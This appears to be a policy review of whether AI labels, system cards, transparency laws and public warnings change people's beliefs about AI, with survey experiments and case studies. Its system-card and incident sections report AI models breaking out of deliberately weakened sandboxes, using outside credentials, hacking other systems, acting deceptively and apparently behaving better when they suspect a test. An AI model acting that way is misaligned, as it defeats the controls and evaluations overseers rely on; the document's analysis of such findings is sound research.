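*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) provides the best evidence on text. It tested a label on a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in learning about the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation.

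The label affected perceived accuracy less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. At the time, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology, so part of the reaction may have been surprise. If so, the effect could be smaller now.

A label can lower an article's perceived accuracy without correcting a false belief, because how an article was made is weak evidence about whether it is true. Experiments that vary both the origin and the truth of a claim are more informative, and several find that labels also make people doubt true content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels reduced trust in news headlines, even when the headline was true or a human had written it. Readers assumed that AI had written the whole article. A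 similar study by Li and Yang found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share, so the evidence on text is mixed.

In a survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 1,354 people judged news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated pictures, as lawmakers hope, but also made people more hesitant to believe true claims that came with labelled pictures. An earlier experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues couldn't have found this side effect, because all of its images were both AI-generated and misleading.

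The participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging truth. In two studies that Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, warnings about deepfake videos similarly led to blanket scepticism, making viewers more suspicious of genuine videos as well as fake ones.

Labels seem to affect how persuasive a text is less than how accurate people think it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling written arguments as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Similarly, readers in the British experiment thought the labelled article slightly less accurate but supported the policy about as much. People may judge an argument mainly on its content.

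### What people infer from a missing label

When only some posts carry a warning, people tend to find the others more believable. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Researchers first found it in studies of fact-checking labels, where readers assumed that posts without a warning had passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

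Höltervennhoff and colleagues found much the same with AI labels. People who saw labels on AI-generated pictures became more likely to believe false claims accompanied by human-made pictures. This is a serious weakness of the labels, because a real photograph with a false caption can mislead people just as well as a synthetic one.

An invented example shows how the side effect can cancel the benefit. Suppose a feed contains 100 false posts, 25 with AI-generated pictures and 75 with real photographs. Labels lower belief in each of the 25 by 12 percentage points and raise belief in each of the other 75 by 4. The average change is

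(25 × −12 + 75 × 4) ÷ 100 = 0

so the labels have corrected nothing overall, although a study of the 25 labelled posts alone would report a clear success. If half of the false posts had AI-generated pictures, the same labels would lower average belief by 4 points. The case for labelling therefore gets stronger as AI-generated pictures make up more of the misinformation that people see. The calculation leaves out true posts with AI-generated pictures, which people would wrongly doubt.

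In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people read Airbnb host profiles written by humans. Telling them that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, and most feeds now mix human and AI content.

Article 50 doesn't require all AI-generated content to be labelled. Private individuals who post AI-generated pictures for non-professional reasons are exempt, as is text that a human editor has properly reviewed. Content generated before 2 August 2026 doesn't need a label either. Most platforms rely on users to declare AI content, and a screenshot can strip out the hidden data that identifies it. Readers who assume that a person made an unlabelled post will often be wrong, and a post made by a person can still be false.

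Labels that warn of possible deception address the belief that matters more directly than labels that describe a picture's origin. In the experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that labels giving only the AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, while labels about potential harm discouraged sharing more. But someone has to check a post before labelling it misleading, which takes longer than detecting that AI made it. Posts that nobody has checked may then gain credibility in the same way.

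## Can model cards and frontier safety reports inform the public?

Developers use model cards and system cards to report how a chatbot performed in tests and what it might help a criminal do. People can't learn this from a label that only identifies the chatbot as an AI. Some governments now require developers to publish part of this information.

Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, originally proposed a much smaller document to help people compare models before choosing one. A card would show how well a model worked for different groups as well as on average. The buyer of a smile detector, for example, could check whether it made more mistakes on some people's faces than on others'. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists nine sections in the original design, covering what the model is, what it is for, which groups or conditions might affect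 its performance, how its developers measured that performance, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical concerns, and warnings and advice for users.

*A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) says that model cards were supposed to be one or two pages long. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that policymakers and less technical users would read them, not just developers. They also recognised that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty.

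### From two pages to 319

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card. At two minutes a page, it would take more than ten hours to read. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to the public.

Most people who open a model card will probably read only the summary. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic also raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

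That is useful and fairly plain, but the ratings don't include probabilities. One reader might take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred, while another might take it to mean one in a million, so neither could use the word to check whether their own estimate was too high or too low.

The rest of a card is for specialists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a guide to the card Anthropic published in November, covers sections on biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns, cheating during training, honesty, tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, and the model's welfare. Even documents this long omit basic facts. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the size of Mythos 5, its architecture, or its training data and methods.

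Cards can also change after journalists have covered them. Two days after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 appeared, the company corrected several figures labeled with the wrong model's name and one result attributed to the wrong setting. The errors were small, but anyone who wrote about the card on the day of its release used the uncorrected version.

### What companies must publish

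California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, they must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use.

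Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in their reports how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A system card can serve as the transparency report, so companies that already published cards didn't need to create a new document.

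SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A company therefore doesn't have to publish how often its chatbot is wrong about drug interactions. The law was not designed to correct everyday overtrust in chatbots, so it would be unfair to judge it mainly on that.

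The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. These rules cover statements anywhere, not just in the published reports, so they could apply to a blog post or an interview. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers.

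Some of the most informative material goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. The state's public records law does not cover these reports. The office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, so the public may learn that an incident happened but not which company was responsible.

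New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure to regulators and less to the public.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| For the public | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summary of training data |
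| For the regulator only | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice disclose more than the summary of training data. They give the European Commission's AI Office a full safety report on each of their most capable models, but publish a summarised version only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. New York will create an office that publishes its own annual reports, which could help people who would never read a company's model card.

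For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%. The Californian fine is unlikely to deter such a company by itself. A public finding that the company had misled people about catastrophic risk might deter it more, since customers and investors would hear about it.

### How complete the documents are

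Many model cards from outside the largest companies have included little information about risk. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Only 17.4% had a completed section on risks and limitations. The figure is old and covers many small models uploaded by hobbyists and students, so it is a poor guide to what frontier developers disclose.

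More recent cards are hard to compare with each other. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face cards and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and even licence information appeared under eight. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

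Mamirov and colleagues then had AI systems score the public documentation of 50 models for completeness. Across all 50, the documentation lost 74% of the available points for deception, 62% for hallucinations and 58% for child safety. Documentation from frontier developers including Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80% overall, while most providers scored below 60%.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, is less favorable to some of the same companies. Its third edition, from December 2025, gave 13 companies an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in May 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes in the questions and the mix of companies, so the lower average doesn't prove that companies became more secretive.

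xAI can come near the top of one ranking and the bottom of the other because the two measure different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their marks to safety evaluations and critical risks. The Stanford index also asks about matters on which companies disclose much less, such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. "Transparent" in a headline about either ranking could therefore mislead readers who don't know what the researchers counted.

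Neither ranking measures whether the disclosures are true. A company could describe a badly designed test in great detail and score well. To catch that, somebody has to repeat the test, and companies rarely publish enough information to do so. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the settings used to run the model. When a developer and an outside group had reported the same result, the outside group gave these details in 16.6% of cases and the developer in 0.0%.

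For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Many of these gaps could be due to different test settings rather than dishonesty, but readers can't check this unless the settings are reported.

### Who reads them

Researchers know much more about what model cards contain than about what readers take from them. According to *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), the users of model cards are often developers checking whether a model suits their product. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared cards with ethical guidelines and found that developers wrote mostly about capability and reliability, and less about fairness or users' autonomy. All ten cards they examined described the model's data or testing, but only six assessed the risks of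 using the model.

In 10 or 12 interviews (the paper gives both figures), Reuel and colleagues asked technical evaluators, engineers and people who work on policy what they need from a report. Their system now has separate displays for researchers and policy readers, which is sensible because the two groups ask different questions.

A 2022 study by Anamaria Crisan and colleagues may come closest to testing model cards on ordinary readers. It examined interactive cards, which let people explore the documentation and try out the model. The 30 participants included machine-learning experts and analysts who use AI models at work but have no formal training in AI. They thought aloud while using standard or interactive cards. Crisan and colleagues concluded that good design and interactivity helped orient the analysts. But these analysts had a professional reason to understand the model, and the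 study interviewed participants without measuring how accurate their beliefs were.

None of these studies tested whether the public reads model cards, understands them or judges AI more accurately afterwards. The record of other long disclosures is discouraging. Hardly anyone opened the software licences that Bakos and colleagues studied, and those were much shorter than 319 pages. People who look up a system card are probably more curious than people buying software, but they must be few compared with chatbot users.

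### One result on its way to the headlines

Most people will learn about a system card's findings from the news, if at all, and news coverage can distort them. One finding that could be distorted comes from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic tested whether the model would break the rules of a sandbox, an enclosed computer environment meant to keep it away from other systems, which the company had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

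Two qualifications make the 3.1% hard to interpret. The weakened sandbox gave the model openings that a secure system would not, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. But compared with other recent Claude models, its outputs more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. If that suspicion improved its behavior, the test could understate how often it would use such an opening in real work. Reporting only one of these qualifications may leave readers worse informed than reporting neither.

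Anthropic's website announcement of the model, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens with achievements in coding, electronics and physics. Its menu lists safety and alignment sixth of eight topics.

Two security news sites put the sandbox result in their headlines, but without the numbers. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) kept the main qualifications in the full article. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) had a one-line description below its headline, for search engines and social media.

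| Detail | Pogorelec, article | Pogorelec, headline | Kovacs, headline | Kovacs, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result came from a test | Yes | No | No | Yes ("controlled tests") |
| Anthropic had weakened the sandbox | Yes | No | No | No |
| The rate was 3.1% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model often suspected a test | Yes | No | No | No |

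Both headlines are accurate if the comparison is with Mythos 5, since the rate fell by 92%. Compared with Opus 5.5, the improvement was two scenarios per thousand, which is barely newsworthy. Readers can't tell from either headline which model the new one improved on. "Controlled tests" is also a poor substitute for "deliberately weakened", because it may make people think of tight security.

Readers of consumer news could easily have missed the result. Gangwar (2026) began *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* with three summary points about improvements, speed, price and who could use the models. None covered safety, although the article mentioned that earlier versions had gone "rogue in testing".

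Headlines always lose detail, and one result covered in a handful of articles is too little evidence to conclude that journalists usually get system cards wrong. Still, the example shows that accurate reporting can leave people with very different impressions depending on how far they read. Someone who saw only the headline might be reassured that the new model breaks out less, or alarmed that it breaks out at all, and nobody seems to have tested which reaction readers have.

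Specialist writers can preserve more. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* condensed the 303-page card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, into 21 minutes. It tells the frightening story of how the model escaped a sandbox and emailed a researcher, but includes the crucial fact that a simulated user had told the model to try to escape.

### Informing people or reassuring them

The best argument for system cards is that expert readers use them to find weaknesses. Three days after the Mythos 5.2 card appeared, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, pointed out an important omission. The card gave little or no estimate of whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had used tools that examine a model's internal activity to check whether Mythos 5.2 recognised tests. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated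 audit, the evidence suggested that this recognition had shaped something the model did, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

Without that estimate, readers can't know how far to trust the card's other results, including the 3.1%. An outsider could identify the problem only because Anthropic had published the 43%. A document that is useless to most customers can let a few experts check the people who wrote it, as with the detailed inspection records that Ho recommends for restaurants.

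Mowshowitz is another such reader. He accepted some of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected others, including its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. METR had recently estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to three. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic had not made clear what biological test result would have crossed its next threshold. Publishing test results is a weaker safeguard than it appears if the company can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing them.

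Outside evaluators also face limits. METR (2026) contributed a section to the Mythos 5.2 card under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. METR based its findings on access to the model and some information from the company, whereas its separate assessment of research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information. METR disclosed all this, but a newspaper reader who learns that "independent experts tested the model" would probably not guess that the company could edit what they wrote.

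Publishing disclosures may also change how companies behave, even if few people read them. A developer that must report its risk assessments has a reason to carry them out, and staff may try harder to fix a failure if they know outsiders will read about it. SB 53 adds a legal reason to be accurate. These effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Anthropic published a worse risk rating in September, so at least one company will include unwelcome conclusions in its system card. However, it attributed the change to incidents in its tests, and it was publishing system cards before the law existed, so the rating is weak evidence that the law changed its behavior.

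The opposite worry is that the documents mainly reassure people. A 300-page report makes a company look careful, and people may trust its model more because the report exists, without learning anything from it. Liang and colleagues found that adding model cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded models. Those users may have learned that a model suited their needs, or the card may have made it look more professional. We can't tell which from download counts, and people choosing software on Hugging Face may behave very differently from people who see a news story about Mythos.

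On this evidence, system cards are probably worth requiring for researchers, regulators and specialist writers, who have already used them to find gaps. Their effect on company conduct is uncertain, and neither their power to inform people nor their power to reassure them has been tested. They are a poor way to correct the public's beliefs directly. The public benefits only if someone else accurately summarizes 319 pages in a few sentences, which SB 53 doesn't require.

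## Do statements about frontier AI progress and danger change public beliefs?

Few people will read a 319-page system card, but many will hear forecasts that AI could soon do their job or warnings that it might one day wipe out humanity. These messages are short and easy to understand, and several experiments have tested how people respond to them. Most measured how worried people became rather than how accurate their beliefs were.

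### A forecast with three dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts thought AI could replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different date for this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group received no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and answered questions about worry and policy.

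According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), AI forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job losses or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups given forecasts were more concerned about unemployment than the fourth group, but their policy preferences did not differ.

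UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible than a claim about the next two years. It also reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is inconsistent with both this result and the abstract. Each group had about 610 people, so the study could easily have missed differences of less than about 0.16 standard deviations between forecast dates.

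Menon and Zhang may have been unfair to participants in calling Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The three forecasts contradicted each other, so if each group had fully believed the forecast it read, at least two of the three would have ended up with a false belief.

The forecast's 2026 deadline has arrived. The best public models can complete much longer software tasks than any model could in March 2024, but AI has not replaced most teachers, nurses or software engineers. People who dismissed the forecast were therefore mostly right about jobs, though some may have underestimated how much the technology would improve.

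The same texts might be more convincing today, because many readers have since watched a chatbot do part of their own work. But in the LEAP surveys, the public's average rating of AI's likely impact barely rose over nine months of rapid progress, so people may be slow to react to events as well as forecasts.

### Speeches and specific figures

Political arguments about AI and jobs did change what people wanted from government. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy one of three invented political statements, or none. Among people shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements promised particular policies, which may be why they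 affected policy views more than a date did.

The statements did not make people more active. The optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% signed.

Specific information may change beliefs more than a general forecast does. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), employers who were told the automation potential of particular occupations revised their estimates, while other employers' estimates stayed stable. Employers who read about tax advisers and auditors also raised their estimates for tax clerks. An employer can compare a figure for a named occupation with their own guess, which is much harder to do with a claim that transformative AI will arrive in 2030.

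### Arguments that AI could end humanity

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again.

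In the main poll, 65% of respondents gave the same estimate as before, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In a group of 500, those percentages mean that roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each of those 175 people had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time, so it isn't certain that the arguments raised estimates.

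Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Many of those who lowered theirs said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The first poll had only 40 participants, but it suggests that a message meant to be balanced could easily reduce concern.

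The answer format also affected people's estimates. They gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. When they used a slider, they changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. A regulator who found a rise of one or two points after a warning would need to rule out such effects before attributing the rise to the warning.

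One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. This is a reason to be careful with studies that ask only which messages people find compelling. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans repeatedly choose the most and least compelling of four messages about AI. Existential risk came last of six themes, and jobs and children did best. These rankings don't show that any of the messages changed a belief.

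The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. Participants read that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but their own estimates had started at a median of 11% and an average of 24%. One reader of the results suggested that people had moved towards the experts' number. If each person moved a fifth of the way to 5%, someone who started at 24% would fall to about 20%, and someone who started at 1% would rise to about 2%. A campaigner trying to raise estimates would consider this a failure, even though these people would have used what they learned about experts. But only about 45 people read each argument in the main poll, so the argument's last place could also be chance.

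### An evening at Harvard

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have had a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

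The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% (counted as 50%) to 60–80% (counted as 70%). The average rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
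| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 70% is also very weak evidence about the public, because these people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the end of humanity. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. Their median answer before the talk was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in a 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

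The study also cannot show how much of the rise the talk caused, because it had no control group. Some people would have changed their answers just because someone asked them twice. Others may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who left early may have been the least impressed. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

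It's still plausible that the event changed some minds. Newcomers moved the most, as one would expect if they were learning something, though they may also have been the most open to social pressure. Estimates rose, unlike in the first AI Impacts poll, even though the moderator raised counterarguments throughout the 35-minute conversation. One difference is that Soares could answer the counterarguments.

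People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little about the topic. Nobody knows the true probability, so this extra confidence isn't evidence of better judgement.

### Do distant dangers distract from present ones?

Critics worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, or read no headlines.

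Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, a borderline result. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where people considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

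The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people dismiss present harms. But survey respondents can give both a high rating, while newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so the experiments don't test whether existential risk crowds out other problems in the press or the legislature.

A longer text can affect other beliefs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

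The fall in confidence in safety testing is less certain than it looks, because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading, and they may have given lower answers afterwards only because the questions had changed. The experiment also assessed the alarming texts only by comparing before-and-after answers. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms, saying that it "thinks" and "makes decisions". This wording had little effect on their views.

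### Who gives the warning

A message's content often matters more than who delivers it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 US adults a text about AI's environmental benefits or harms, from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. The table shows how far each text moved beliefs on a scale from −100 (AI harms the environment) to 100 (AI helps it).

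| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Readers of the positive message ended up about 50 points apart from readers of the negative one, and who delivered the message made little difference. These effects are large, but the two messages can't both have corrected the same belief. Each gave one side of a complicated question, and the positive message was mostly about energy use in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. A company could mislead people by selecting facts in the same way, even if everything it disclosed were true.

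Brodeur and colleagues did not test a company as the messenger. Scientists may be less effective messengers on AI than on other subjects. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that US adults view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research is having unintended consequences. People with that concern might still accept a scientist's warning about such consequences.

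Warnings from AI companies are harder to interpret than the tobacco companies' admissions, because an AI company that warns of danger may also be advertising how powerful its product is. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling described such statements as "part fundraising", while the consultant Paul Keary said that some executives think the warnings reflect genuine concern.

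There is a little evidence on how the public reacts to statements about frontier AI progress and danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people recorded their reactions to a script as they heard it. The July 2026 script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this part fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

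Zhang (2026) published data from a more systematic test in *Data for*, an article on who defines the risks of AI. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each saw a social media post about an AI risk, attributed at random to one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists and governments. The survey measured trust, fear and how credible people found the post. These measures could show whether people believe a company less than a scientist, but not whether the post made their beliefs more accurate.

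### Showing people what AI has done

In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that people on both political sides then found catastrophic risks plausible.

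These were small focus groups, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. They also changed other parts of the script, for example by acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. They were trying to find a persuasive case for regulation. Still, a real incident would plausibly persuade people more than a warning, since people don't have to trust an executive's prediction to believe it.

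An incident can also mislead people, because it shows that something is possible but not how often it happens or whether it would happen in ordinary use. Someone who learns that a model escaped its sandbox may conclude that models do this often. A notice would need to give the rate and the test conditions too, which would probably make it less gripping.

Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of language models performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Such a video could correct someone who thinks AI can't do a particular task, but if it shows only a success, it may also make AI look more reliable than it is.

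Some survey evidence suggests that people who know more about AI's abilities worry more. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, 79% of those who scored highest on a quiz about current AI considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. But some of the correct quiz answers were that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who were already alarmed may have guessed these answers, so the survey doesn't show that teaching the facts would increase concern.

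### What a notice about extinction could correct

Raising someone's estimate of extinction risk from 11% to 20% doesn't correct an error, because there is no agreed number to compare it with. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and 1,321 of them answered the question that the Harvard survey adapted. Kestin and Soares report that the median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. The average is higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. A company could truthfully quote the median to reassure people, while a campaigner could quote the average to alarm them.

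It also isn't obvious which experts to count. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. A regulator who counted only safety researchers would get a different answer from one who counted everyone in the field, and neither choice is clearly wrong.

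People can, however, be wrong about what experts think. Survey results contradict both the belief that almost no AI researchers take extinction seriously and the belief that most of them expect it. A notice could give the spread of estimates, the date of the survey and the main reasons researchers disagree. A test of the notice should ask people afterwards what AI researchers think, rather than how frightened they themselves are. None of the experiments described here did this.

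The effect of showing people test results is also untested. None of these experiments randomly showed some people a measured result, such as how long a software task the best models can complete, and then checked whether they judged current AI more accurately than people who hadn't seen it. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a trial registered in June 2026 with 1,500 planned participants, some of whom would watch videos about how technology can replace or complement workers. Its main outcomes are expectations, policy preferences and willingness to learn new skills, so it won't show whether test results make people's judgments of current AI more accurate.

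## What can governments make AI companies say, and what have they ordered so far?

An American regulator who wants an AI company to correct a false belief can sue. If the company's advertising deceived people, the remedy can include a correction, as it did for Listerine, but the regulator has to show where the false belief came from. A legislature can instead require every company in the industry to carry a notice, whether or not any of them has misled anyone. Such a law has to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them.

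### The test for corrective advertising

The FTC has to prove deception before it can order a correction. Henderson (2000) explains in *Novartis Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, the appeal in the Doan's case, that an advertisement is deceptive if it makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The FTC normally presumes that claims about safety or effectiveness matter. It also doesn't have to show that the claim worked. Novartis argued that Doan's market share had barely grown, but the court said this made no difference.

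The claim can also be literally true but misleading. The Doan's advertisements said the pills were for back pain and contained an ingredient that other painkillers lacked. Both statements were true, but together they implied that Doan's worked better.

Ordering a correction requires two further findings, which Wright set out in the Listerine case. The advertising must have played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false belief, and the belief must be likely to linger after the advertising stops. If the belief would fade on its own, an order to stop the advertising is enough.

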